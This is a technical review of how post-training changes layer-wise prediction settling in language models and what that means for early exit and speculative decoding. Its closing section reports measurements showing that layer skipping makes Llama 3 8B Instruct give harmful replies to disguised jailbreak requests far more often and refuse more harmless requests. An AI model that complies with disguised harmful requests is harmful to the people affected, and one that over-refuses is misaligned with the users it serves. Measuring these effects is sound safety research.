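To isolate the effect of alignment training, a researcher would take two copies of one base model, train one to be helpful, honest and harmless, train the other on an equal amount of unrelated text, and compare their late gaps. The second copy controls for the amount of training, which matters because predictions seem to settle later as pretraining goes on.

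Each kind of training would also need repeat runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe and different random seeds. They recorded which internal features in one layer tend to be active together with features in a later layer, and compared models by the 10,000 strongest of these links. On a scale from 0 to 1, supervised fine-tuning moved the links about 0.06 from the base model, but two runs of the same recipe differed by 0.034 to 0.038. DPO with the same number of steps moved them by 0.032 to 0.036, barely more than the 0.030 to 0.033 between its own reruns.

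These training runs were very short, and the measure is unrelated to settling. Still, they show that a difference between one base model and one descendant can be partly due to chance. All of Zhou's pairs are single runs, and so are the checkpoints that developers release after each stage.

One of Zhou's six pairs gives some evidence about which stage matters. The chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received only supervised fine-tuning, yet its curve still lies above the base model's. A wider gap therefore doesn't require preference training or reinforcement learning, at least before controlling for text, template or final confidence.

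### Four combinations of early and late layers

In his companion paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou asks whether tuned late layers do their work on any input or only on what tuned early layers pass them. The test compares a base model with a descendant, meaning any model made from it by further training:

1. Give both models the same plain prompt, without a chat template. While they agree on the next token, append it to the text. Stop where they first disagree.
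2. Cut both models at about 60 per cent of their depth.
3. Run the text through all four combinations of early layers (base or descendant) and late layers (base or descendant).
4. For each combination, take the final score of the descendant's preferred token minus the score of the base model's preferred token.

Write $Y(E, L)$ for this lead, where $E$ is the source of the early layers and $L$ the source of the late ones. With $B$ for base and $D$ for descendant, the effect of switching to the descendant's late layers is

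$$\Delta_B = Y(B,D) - Y(B,B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(D,D) - Y(D,B),$$

after the base model's early layers and after the descendant's own, respectively. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B.$$

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised the lead by 2.439 logits when they followed tuned early layers, but by 0.759, less than a third as much, when they followed base early layers. The difference is $C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$. The tuned model's token rose to first place in 51 per cent of cases after tuned early layers and in 22 per cent after base ones.

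The interaction was positive in all five pairs and at every cut Zhou tried, from 40 per cent of the model's depth to the last layer. First disagreements are unusual positions, and the interaction was only 56 per cent as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The choice of token at a disagreement can still matter, since Meta's tuned Llama was 3.2 percentage points more accurate on school maths problems when it started from its own token instead of the base model's.

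$C$ measures how much the late change depends on earlier layers, not how late a prediction settles. Zhou measures the scores only after the last layer, so a model's prediction could settle at the same layer as its base model's even if $C$ is large. Across the four model families that appear in both of his studies, $C$ and the widening of the gap don't rise together. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B have the largest values of $C$, at 2.53 and 1.85, but their gaps widened least when Zhou grafted tuned late MLPs into the base model. This pattern makes sense because late layers that rely heavily on tuned early layers should do little in a base model, but four families are too few to establish it.

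$C$ can be positive even if the late layers don't treat tuned early states in any special way. As an invented example, suppose the descendant's late layers double whatever lead the base model's late layers would give, then add 1.76 in favour of the descendant's token.

| Early layers | Lead with base late layers | Lead with descendant late layers | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.00 | −0.24 | +0.76 |
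| Descendant | +0.50 | +2.76 | +2.26 |

Here $C$ is 1.5, close to Zhou's average, even though the late layers only sharpen and add a fixed preference. His checks on the cut, the choice of tokens and the alignment of the two models' internal coordinates don't rule out this possibility.

There is separate evidence that early layers steer later ones. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied models after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, and found that a representation of the task formed in early layers selects which pathways later layers use. Both effects probably contribute to $C$.

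### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou then applied the test to seven released models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut for each. Three come from Tulu 3, an openly documented project whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Descendant | $C$ (logits) | Bootstrap interval |
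|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| R1-Distill | +1.39 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 | 1.45 to 1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | 1.56 to 1.74 |
| Tulu, after DPO | +1.73 | 1.64 to 1.83 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 | 2.09 to 2.32 |

A large late change can occur without fine-tuned early layers. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on maths solutions, the late layers raised the lead on maths prompts by 3.43 logits when run after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when run after OpenMath2's own.

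Zhou also trained two controls by continuing the base model's ordinary next-token training, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both became nearly 5 per cent better at predicting text in their field, yet their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. So further training doesn't automatically produce a positive $C$. But the control runs were much smaller than a commercial post-training run, and the biomedical model reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts.

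Along the Tulu line, $C$ rises by 0.46 with supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 with DPO and 0.47 with reinforcement learning. More than half of the total rise occurs at the DPO stage, but Zhou rightly warns against reading the line as a causal breakdown by stage. Each checkpoint's predictions disagree with the base model's at different positions and over different tokens. DPO also started from the supervised fine-tuned model, so its effect might have been smaller or larger in a different order. And a higher $C$ can come from a bigger late change as well as from a more dependent one. Separate values of $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_D$ would help distinguish the two, but Zhou doesn't report them for these checkpoints.

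The training data seem to matter at least as much as the training stage. OpenMath2, the first Tulu checkpoint and R1-Distill (the Llama counterpart of DeepSeek's Qwen-based reasoning models) all had only supervised training, yet their interactions differ by up to 1.9 logits. That is more than the change from the DPO step in Tulu.

### The same answers from different requests

Zhou's controlled experiment varied only how the training prompts asked for an answer format. He fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, the data formats JSON and XML, or the answer spelled backwards. The prompts asked for the format in ordinary words in one version and used an invented code for each format, such as "::DAX::", in the other. The problems, answers, objective and number of training steps were identical, and the models gave the requested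 format at least 99.8 per cent of the time in every run.

| Base model and seed | $C$, familiar instruction | $C$, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

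The average differences are +5.56 logits for Qwen and +4.18 for Llama. In both models, every run with codes has a higher $C$ than every run with familiar instructions. If the codes made no difference, complete separation in the same direction in both models would occur about once in 200 tries.

Zhou first compared the correct token with the base model's top-ranked alternative for each prompt, but that alternative was the same for the familiar and coded prompts in only 2 of 468 cases, so he switched to a shared alternative before pooling the results. Without a comparison token, the difference is still +4.13 for Llama but falls to +2.15 for Qwen, with an interval that starts at 0.06. Two of Llama's three coded runs also have a negative $C$, so the experiment supports a shift towards dependence, but not a general rule that new cues make late layers dependent.

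A plausible explanation is that the base model already represents a request like "answer in JSON", so a change in the late layers can use that representation directly. The base model has no representation of an invented code, so the early layers have to learn one.

This experiment doesn't involve helpfulness or safety, and both versions use plain supervised fine-tuning. The same stage, with the same answers, can therefore produce quite different divisions between early and late layers. Zhou doesn't report the convergence gap for these 12 models. Measuring it would be an easy way to find out whether dependence and delay occur together, since the experiment already controls for all the confounds of released models.

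### Which stage sharpens the output?

A training stage that sharpens predictions can appear to delay them, because sharper outputs widen an unmatched convergence gap. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues measured sharpness at the first token of answers to 22,267 factual questions. They followed Tulu 3 and Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

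| Stage | Tulu: entropy (nats) | Tulu: logit margin | Zephyr: entropy (nats) | Zephyr: logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.625 | 1.256 | 3.148 | 1.586 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.818 | 1.465 | 1.981 | 1.466 |
| DPO | 2.150 | 1.776 | 0.698 | 3.847 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.936 | 2.024 | – | – |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 48 per cent of the total fall in entropy in both lines. DPO accounts for 40 per cent in Tulu and the remaining 52 per cent in Zephyr. In Zephyr, however, the margin dipped slightly after supervised fine-tuning and then more than doubled with DPO, so the first stage seems to have removed unlikely tokens without strengthening the most likely one.

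Tulu's figures are easier to interpret because its answers stayed at 2 to 4 tokens throughout, whereas Zephyr's grew from about 3 tokens to between 29 and 41. A long answer often opens with a phrase like "The capital of", so its first token may be an easy grammatical word when the base model's first token was a name.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in story writing. It measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations a model has at each step. In one public pipeline, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor most, and DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, caused further drops of similar size. The effect of each stage also varied with the training recipe and model size.

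Preference training doesn't stand out in other internal measurements either. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall pairings listed earlier in the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A classifier reading the pairings from the model's internal vectors improved from 79 to 95 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

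Reinforcement learning stands out on a different measure, the number of dimensions a model's internal vectors effectively use. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed a later Tulu model and found that this number fell steadily during reinforcement learning, but not during the two stages before it. Which stage matters most evidently depends on the measure.

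### Confident errors and the late layers

*The Alignment Paradox* argues mainly that post-training makes models confidently wrong much more often. Huang and colleagues call an error confident when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. But their counts conflict with each other, even for what appear to be the same models and questions.

| Model | Main comparison: base, tuned | Sum of the breakdown by dataset: base, tuned |
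|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97, 1,366 | 63, 1,630 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50, 1,768 | 92, 924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38, 596 | 23, 672 |

Even the direction of the change in accuracy is inconsistent. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent after tuning in the main comparison, but rises on both datasets in the breakdown. In every version, confident errors are rare in base models and at least ten times as common in tuned models that use their chat template. The numbers don't support a precise multiple or the claim that tuning lowers accuracy.

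Huang and colleagues tested three models without the template, and 51 per cent of the increase remained in Mistral 7B, 34 per cent in Qwen3 8B and 15 per cent in Llama 3 8B. They attribute most of the increase to the weights and not to the template, but their counts contradict this for Qwen and Llama. Zhou's replay test gave a similar result, with the template accounting for more than half of the delay. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the base models also saw two worked examples, while the tuned models, according to the appendix, saw none.

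They then used the logit lens to see in which layers confidence arises, looking only at answers that ended with high confidence. In Mistral's 32 layers, the margin stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26 and then passed 4 within three layers. The base model's few confident answers followed the same path, so tuning did not cause the late rise, though it did make confident answers much more common.

The layers of commitment are more informative. For wrong answers, the average rose from 27.94 to 28.36 of 32 layers in Mistral, and from 32.12 to 35.34 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. These shifts are similar to those reported earlier for correct answers. All these answers passed the same confidence threshold, and sharpening alone doesn't change the layer of commitment, so sharpening probably doesn't explain Qwen's three-layer shift.

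A faulty reading is a more likely explanation. An average of 35.34 out of 36 means the final token often ranked first only at the last layer. The same result would appear if the raw lens couldn't decode the layers just before it, a failure Billa found in another Qwen model. The sample also included only 50 wrong answers from the base model, and the two versions received different prompts.

Huang and colleagues also give two accounts of the middle layers. They report in the main text that entropy stays above 2 nats there in every group, but in the appendix that it collapses at layer 16 in the tuned models. If the appendix is right, tuning changes the prediction well before the late layers.

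Their detection results suggest that the layer of commitment is a poor warning sign of errors. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Among confident answers, the commitment layer scored 0.61 in Mistral and 0.50 in Qwen. The entropy of the final output did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

Checking whether repeated samples agree gave AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.52, but the Qwen figure can't be right as reported. The same row lists 95 per cent of errors caught with no false alarms, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

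Classifiers trained on Mistral's internal vectors separated correct answers from confident errors with scores of 0.74 to 0.81, and ten rounds of DPO barely changed those scores. That would mean DPO did not remove the information that distinguishes the two. But the test requires 2,000 confident errors, more than any of the study's counts for Mistral's base or released chat version, so it isn't clear which answers the test used. Changes to prompting or decoding removed at most about 8 per cent of confident errors when they also had to preserve 97 per cent of correct answers.

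### Does DPO widen margins without limit?

Huang and colleagues trace the overconfidence to DPO's objective. Let $\Delta$ be how much further training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the frozen reference model. The loss for one pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Its slope is

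$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

This is nonzero at every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap between the answers always lowers the loss a little. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that training drives the margin towards infinity.

The slope shrinks very quickly, however. With $\beta = 0.1$, its size is 0.05 at $\Delta = 0$, about 0.0007 at $\Delta = 50$ and about 0.000005 at $\Delta = 100$. If $\Delta$ could move freely along this slope, then after a long training time $t$ it would be roughly

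$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\beta^2 t).$$

Ten times as much training would add only about 23 nats, spread over two answers that may each contain hundreds of tokens. The growth has no limit in theory, but ordinary training stops long before that matters.

The step from $\Delta$ to overconfidence is weaker still. $\Delta$ compares two complete answers, whereas overconfidence concerns the top token and its rivals at one position. Training can widen $\Delta$ just by making the rejected answer less likely. Huang and colleagues say the model will instead scale up its final logits when it lacks the relevant fact. But they assume that the two answers start about equally likely, and multiplying two equal logits by the same number leaves them equal.

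The ordinary next-token loss also has this property. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the slope is above zero for every $p$ below 1. Pretraining uses that loss, and base models still make few confident errors, probably because real text can continue in many ways. The variety of the training data seems to matter more than whether the slope reaches zero. DPO's loss also depends only on the model's output, so the argument doesn't explain why the widening should happen in late layers.

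The training experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Huang and colleagues further trained an already tuned Mistral 7B on 3,000 preference pairs. One round of DPO raised the first-token margin from 3.61 to about 3.9 in most of the tables that report it, and confident errors only from 1,615 to about 1,640. After ten rounds, the margin was 4.51 and there were about 2,140 confident errors. With a modified objective that stops rewarding $\Delta$ beyond a cap, the margin stayed below 3.8 and the model ended with 1,480 confident errors. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, produced larger margins. DPO alone can therefore sharpen a model, though one round had little effect on this already sharp one.

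### What the evidence can assign to each cause

Sharper outputs account for a large part of the apparent delay. In Zhou's replays, matching final confidence roughly halved the difference on chat-model text and removed nearly all of it on base-model text. Every post-training stage in the Tulu line sharpens the output, so this part of the delay cannot be attributed to any single stage.

The remainder can be attributed to post-training in general, but only on chat-like text and for the model pairs tested. The evidence for preference training as the specific cause is weak, because a model without it also showed a higher curve. The evidence for alignment training is weaker still, because no one has trained a model only to be helpful, honest and harmless and then measured when its predictions settle. In Tulu, even reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, which teaches correctness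 more than good conduct, raised both sharpness and the interaction $C$.

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have measured the convergence gap stage by stage, although the necessary Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints are public. The Tulu results suggest that if sharpening drives the gap, it should grow most during supervised fine-tuning, where 48 per cent of the fall in entropy occurs. If dependence on tuned early layers drives the gap, it should grow most during DPO, where 58 per cent of the rise in $C$ occurs. These percentages come from different prompts, so a study would have to measure entropy, $C$ and the gap on the same text, then check which increases remain at matched endpoints.

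## Does later settling make early exit less useful?

Later settling probably makes early exit a little less useful. Early exit saves work by ending a token's computation at an intermediate layer, so it depends on predictions being ready before the last layer. But a delay of a layer or so would matter less than the practical problems early exit already has, and extra training can make intermediate predictions usable much sooner. A bigger concern is that a model may stop refusing harmful requests when it skips layers.

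### Stopping before the last layer

A common exit rule relies on confidence. After each layer, the software applies the output step and stops if the top token's probability is above a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\ell_{\text{exit}} = \min\{\ell : \max_v p_\ell(v) > \lambda\}.$$

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses this rule for classification, where the model chooses among a few labels. In the invented example about the capital of Australia, if the rule checked only the layers in the table, a threshold of 0.6 would make the model stop at layer 28 and answer "Canberra", although that token had led since layer 22. A threshold of 0.28 would make it stop at layer 16 and answer "Sydney".

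A wider convergence gap doesn't always mean later exits under this rule. If post-training only sharpened the predictions at every layer, the model would cross the threshold sooner, even if its gap had grown.

The harder problem is that exiting early skips computation that later tokens may need. When a model writes a token, attention at each layer uses a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token at that layer. Software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If a token stops at layer 20 of 32, the cache has no entries for it at layers 21 to 32, and any later token that runs past layer 20 will need them.

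Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four remedies:

- Run the skipped layers after all when a later token needs them, which gives back much of the saving.
- Copy the exit layer's vector upwards and compute the missing keys and values from it, which is only an approximation.
- Hide exited tokens from the deeper layers, which hurts accuracy.
- Forbid any token to go deeper than the one before it, which leaves no gaps but rules out many exits.

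For Llama 3.2 1B with trained exit layers, they calculated that ideal exits would make generation 3.3 times as fast, with a 6 per cent drop in accuracy. They assumed that filling the cache and choosing the exit took no time. They describe the real gain with the existing remedies as marginal.

Their own method sends exited tokens through compressed 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which fill the cache. It made four models 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B went from 25.3 to 45.0 tokens per second, but a 4-bit copy of the whole model, without exits, reached 47.5. The exits mainly protected accuracy, which was 74.4 per cent with this method, 69.8 for the fully compressed model and 78.2 for the original. Most of the speed gain came from compressing layers, so it is weak evidence about whether predictions are ready early.

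Servers also process many requests together, and their tokens are rarely ready to exit at the same layer. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested rules that make the whole batch stop or continue together. The batch almost never exited early if every token had to be ready first, and the model lost most of its accuracy if a majority or a single ready token was enough.

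### Letting the early layers draft

Speculative decoding avoids the loss of accuracy by checking every guess. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model processes them in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The software keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, discards the rest, and adds one token from the full model.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses self-speculative decoding, in which the model's own first layers write a draft and the remaining layers check it. The check continues from the vectors and cache entries that the draft has already produced, and it fills in the deeper layers' entries so that the cache has no gaps.

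How much later settling affects early exit depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it always takes the top token, a drafted token is accepted exactly when the early layers and the full model have the same top token, as *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains. Sharper final outputs then don't lower the acceptance rate, because sharpening doesn't change the top token.

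If the model samples from its distribution instead, the standard rule accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1, p_L(v)/p_\ell(v))$. Averaged over possible drafts, the chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_v \min\big(p_\ell(v),\, p_L(v)\big).$$

Suppose the early layers split their probability evenly between two tokens. The model would accept 80 per cent of drafts if its final output were (0.7, 0.3), but only 55 per cent if it were (0.95, 0.05). The part of Zhou's gap that comes from sharpening therefore lowers acceptance when the model samples, but not when it takes the top token. Zhou also counted extra late changes of the top token, which could lower acceptance in both cases.

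### What a delay would cost

Let $a$ be the chance that the early layers agree with the full model on a token, $k$ the number of drafted tokens, $c$ the cost of drafting one, and $v$ the cost of the check, both as fractions of a full pass. Each round yields one token from the full model plus however many drafted tokens pass before the first mismatch, so the expected speed-up is

$$\frac{1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k}{kc + v}.$$

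Suppose drafting uses half the layers, the draft has four tokens, and the check takes a full pass. A round then takes as long as $4 \times 0.5 + 1 = 3$ full passes. At 80 per cent agreement, it produces 3.36 tokens on average, a speed-up of 1.12. At 70 per cent, it produces only 2.77, which makes the model slower, at 0.92 times its normal speed. The method breaks even at about 74 per cent agreement.

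This calculation assumes that agreement is equally likely at every position and independent of earlier positions, that time is proportional to the number of layers, and that checking several tokens takes no longer than writing one. It also assumes that the check repeats the draft's work. If the check reused all of that work, its time would fall to 0.5. Real systems can't reuse quite all of it, because the last drafted token has not yet passed through the early layers.

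| Agreement | Draft of 4 | Draft of 2 | Draft of 1 | Draft of 4, work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.20 | up to 1.34 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.13 | up to 1.11 |

Shorter drafts remove the slowdown at 70 per cent agreement. Without reuse, a fall in agreement from 80 to 70 per cent would reduce speed by about 18 per cent with a fixed draft of four tokens, but by about 7 per cent with the best draft length for each agreement rate.

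Measuring the delay in layers gives a similar result. If a base model with 32 layers reached 80 per cent agreement at layer 16 and its tuned version only at layer 17, the speed-up with four drafted tokens would fall from 1.12 to 1.08. A two-layer delay would reduce it to 1.03. The rough estimates of the delay for Qwen2.5 14B, based on its effective depth, were below one layer, which would mean a loss of a few per cent. The loss could be larger if the tuned model's predictions change slowly around the exit layer. Agreement rates for a base model and its tuned version at the same exit layer would answer the question directly, but nobody seems to have published them.

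### How much room do modern models leave?

Wei and colleagues tested how well released models suit early exit without special training. Their early-exit adaptability score combines how much work an exit saves with how closely the exit layer resembles the last one. For an exit at layer $\ell$ of $L$, the saving is the skip ratio $w_\ell = (L-\ell)/L$. For resemblance, they settled on the cosine similarity between the two layers' logits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $\tilde S_\ell$. The score is the average over all possible exits:

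$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} A_\ell.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an exit halfway through the layers with a rescaled similarity of 0.6 would score $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$.

They then ran an oracle test, in which the exit rule uses the final logits, computed in advance. Each token exits at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final ones, and the model outputs that layer's top token. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about 5 points. The table covers 100 prompts each from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

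| Model | Score | MMLU accuracy, full and early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41%, 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54%, 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76%, 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24%, 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41%, 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74%, 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

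The savings from early exit are small. Llama2-7B skips about one and a half of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, and Llama3-8B skips about one layer every 17 tokens. An exit rule without access to the final logits would presumably do worse.

However, the score doesn't predict the savings very well. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama2-7B but skips far less on MMLU. One reason may be that scores fall in a narrow range. Wei and colleagues don't state their $\alpha$, but if it was 0.5 and they rescaled cosines from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, a 32-layer model would score 0.47 with a cosine of zero at every intermediate layer and only 0.67 with perfect similarity from the first layer.

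The oracle test can also underestimate how much early exit could save, so it isn't the upper bound that Wei and colleagues call it. Their oracle waits until the logits of the whole vocabulary are similar to the final layer's. An oracle that waited only for the right top token could often exit sooner, and it would never change the text. For one short coding prompt in the original Llama 7B, Elhoushi and colleagues found that a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average. A perfect predictor could therefore have saved about a quarter of the computation without changing the text. This is a single example from an old model, but it suggests that the similarity rule partly explains the poor result.

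### Is post-training to blame?

Wei and colleagues' direct evidence on post-training is a plot for Qwen3-4B. Measured by cosine similarity, the instruction-tuned version's logits come to resemble its final logits at later layers than the base model's do. Simple sharpening can explain an unmatched convergence gap but not this delay, because cosine similarity ignores any common scaling of the logits. However, adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine similarity without affecting the prediction.

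They attribute the delay to instruction tuning because its training signal acts on the final output. The evidence is thin. It comes from one model family and a figure without scores, and they didn't run the oracle test on the pair. GPT-OSS-20B also complicates this explanation, because OpenAI released it as a post-trained reasoning model, yet it had the highest score and skipped the most layers.

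The same shift happens during ordinary pretraining. Wei and colleagues followed Pythia-12B through its public checkpoints. Early in training, each layer's similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. By the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, similarity had dropped to a low, flat level across the middle layers and rose only near the final layer.

Elhoushi and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model on three different amounts of text. More training text improved the last layer's predictions but made predictions read from the middle layer much worse. The drift is therefore not specific to alignment training, and training a base model for longer may make early exit somewhat less useful before post-training begins.

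Scores also differ widely between released models, and not every family follows the downward trend that Wei and colleagues emphasize. In the Llama family, the score fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.46 for Llama 3 and 0.44 for Llama 3.3. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family.

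To compare architectures, Wei and colleagues tested a dense Qwen3 model, a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model and a Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They conclude that dense models suit early exit best, but GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Because models differ in so many other ways, post-training may be one of the smaller influences on early exit.

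### Training for earlier exits

Ordinary instruction tuning calculates its loss only at the last layer, so nothing rewards intermediate layers for producing a usable prediction. Varshney, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Acceleration of LLaMA Inference by Enabling Intermediate Layer Decoding*, changed this with a method called LITE. They applied the model's own output step at several layers, calculated the usual next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ at each, and trained on the weighted average:

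$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For Llama 2 7B, they gave equal weight to the last layer and to every fourth layer from 8 to 28, and tuned the model on 52,000 instruction examples. The exit rule used a separate confidence threshold for each layer, from 0.95 at layer 8 down to 0.7 at layer 28. It cut the arithmetic by 37.86 per cent in the 7B model and 46.35 per cent in the 13B model, and a language model judge rated the answers about as good as before.

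These figures overstate what a deployed system would gain. Varshney and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of time, and they avoided the missing-entry problem by measuring the savings without a KV cache, a standard way to avoid repeating computation. Still, LITE is itself a form of instruction tuning, so the result shows that tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't have to leave its intermediate predictions unusable.

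Varshney and colleagues' comparison model, tuned in the usual way, wrote poor text from its intermediate layers. A base model does too, so LITE is not evidence that ordinary tuning caused the problem. Elhoushi and colleagues measured the perplexity of the Llama 2 7B base model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and it was 4.32 at the last layer and 1,900 at layer 16.

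LayerSkip lowered the figure at layer 16 to 8.12 and left the last layer's at 4.30. Elhoushi and colleagues continued pretraining on 52 billion tokens, adding losses at earlier layers and randomly skipping layers, the later ones most often. The last layer's accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 46.0 to 43.1 per cent in the 7B model and from 55.2 to 53.7 per cent in the 13B model.

Exiting without a check still worked badly. At layer 16, the retrained 7B model solved about 2 per cent of the school maths problems, against 12 per cent at the last layer. The gains came from self-speculative decoding, which used 8 of the 32 layers as the drafter. With it, the 7B model wrote news summaries 1.86 times as fast and code 1.83 times as fast, with almost no change in quality. The checks accepted 69 per cent of drafted tokens for the summaries and 67 per cent for the code. Those rates probably count every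 token in a draft, including tokens discarded after an earlier mismatch, so they can't be used as $a$ in the formula above. With $a = 0.69$ and drafts of 12 tokens, the formula would predict a slowdown.

Later work has extended this approach but still requires training. A LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B reaches 0.54 on Wei and colleagues' score, against 0.46 for the ordinary model. *HiSpec* (2025) adds a check at an intermediate layer to reject bad drafts before the full model processes them. *LayerRoute* (2026) leaves a small instruction-tuned Qwen model frozen and trains about 1.1 million added parameters to let it skip layers. Early-exit training can still harm the full model. It lowered the accuracy of the final output by about 3 points in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), which trained Gemma models that run the same layers repeatedly.

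Early exit sometimes needs only a simple learned correction. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaced the last five of a model's 26 layers with one trained matrix and a constant, much like a tuned lens. On the one task tested, the shortened model scored 0.618, against 0.619 for the full model, and ran 1.22 times as fast. The late layers seem to have done little more there than convert an answer into readable form. If post-training mostly delays this conversion, a similar correction could recover much of what early exit loses.

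Developers can also use a separate drafter, so it matters less how ready the early layers are. *Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports speed-ups of nearly 5 times on code with a trained drafter called DFlash. The models and hardware differ from LayerSkip's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap in speed-up is much larger than a one-layer delay would cause. *Mirror Speculative Decoding* (2025) combines the two approaches by passing an early layer's top candidates to a separate drafter, which prepares continuations while the full model finishes its work. A late change in the top token does less harm there, provided the final top token was already among the candidates.

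### Do refusals survive skipped layers?

Most tests of early exit measure accuracy on benchmarks, which reveals little about whether a model still behaves safely. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) measured the safety of Llama 3 8B Instruct under layer skipping, in which a token can miss some layers and still pass through later ones. The results may not apply exactly to early exit, which skips all the remaining layers. FlexiDepth uses a trained router to skip whole layers in the second half of the stack, and DiffSkip skips MLPs. Li and Harris trained their own router, also called SafeDepth, partly on whether complete answers were safe. An automatic classifier judged the replies.

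| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| Harmful replies to direct requests (HarmBench) | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.95% | 65.52% | 63.43% | 58.79% |

FlexiDepth lost less than 2 points on MMLU, but it gave harmful replies to disguised requests five times as often as the full model. It also refused more harmless requests, so skipping layers made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more compliant. Li and Harris's router recovered some of the lost safety, but it still gave harmful replies to disguised requests more than three times as often as the full model, and its MMLU score was 8 points lower.

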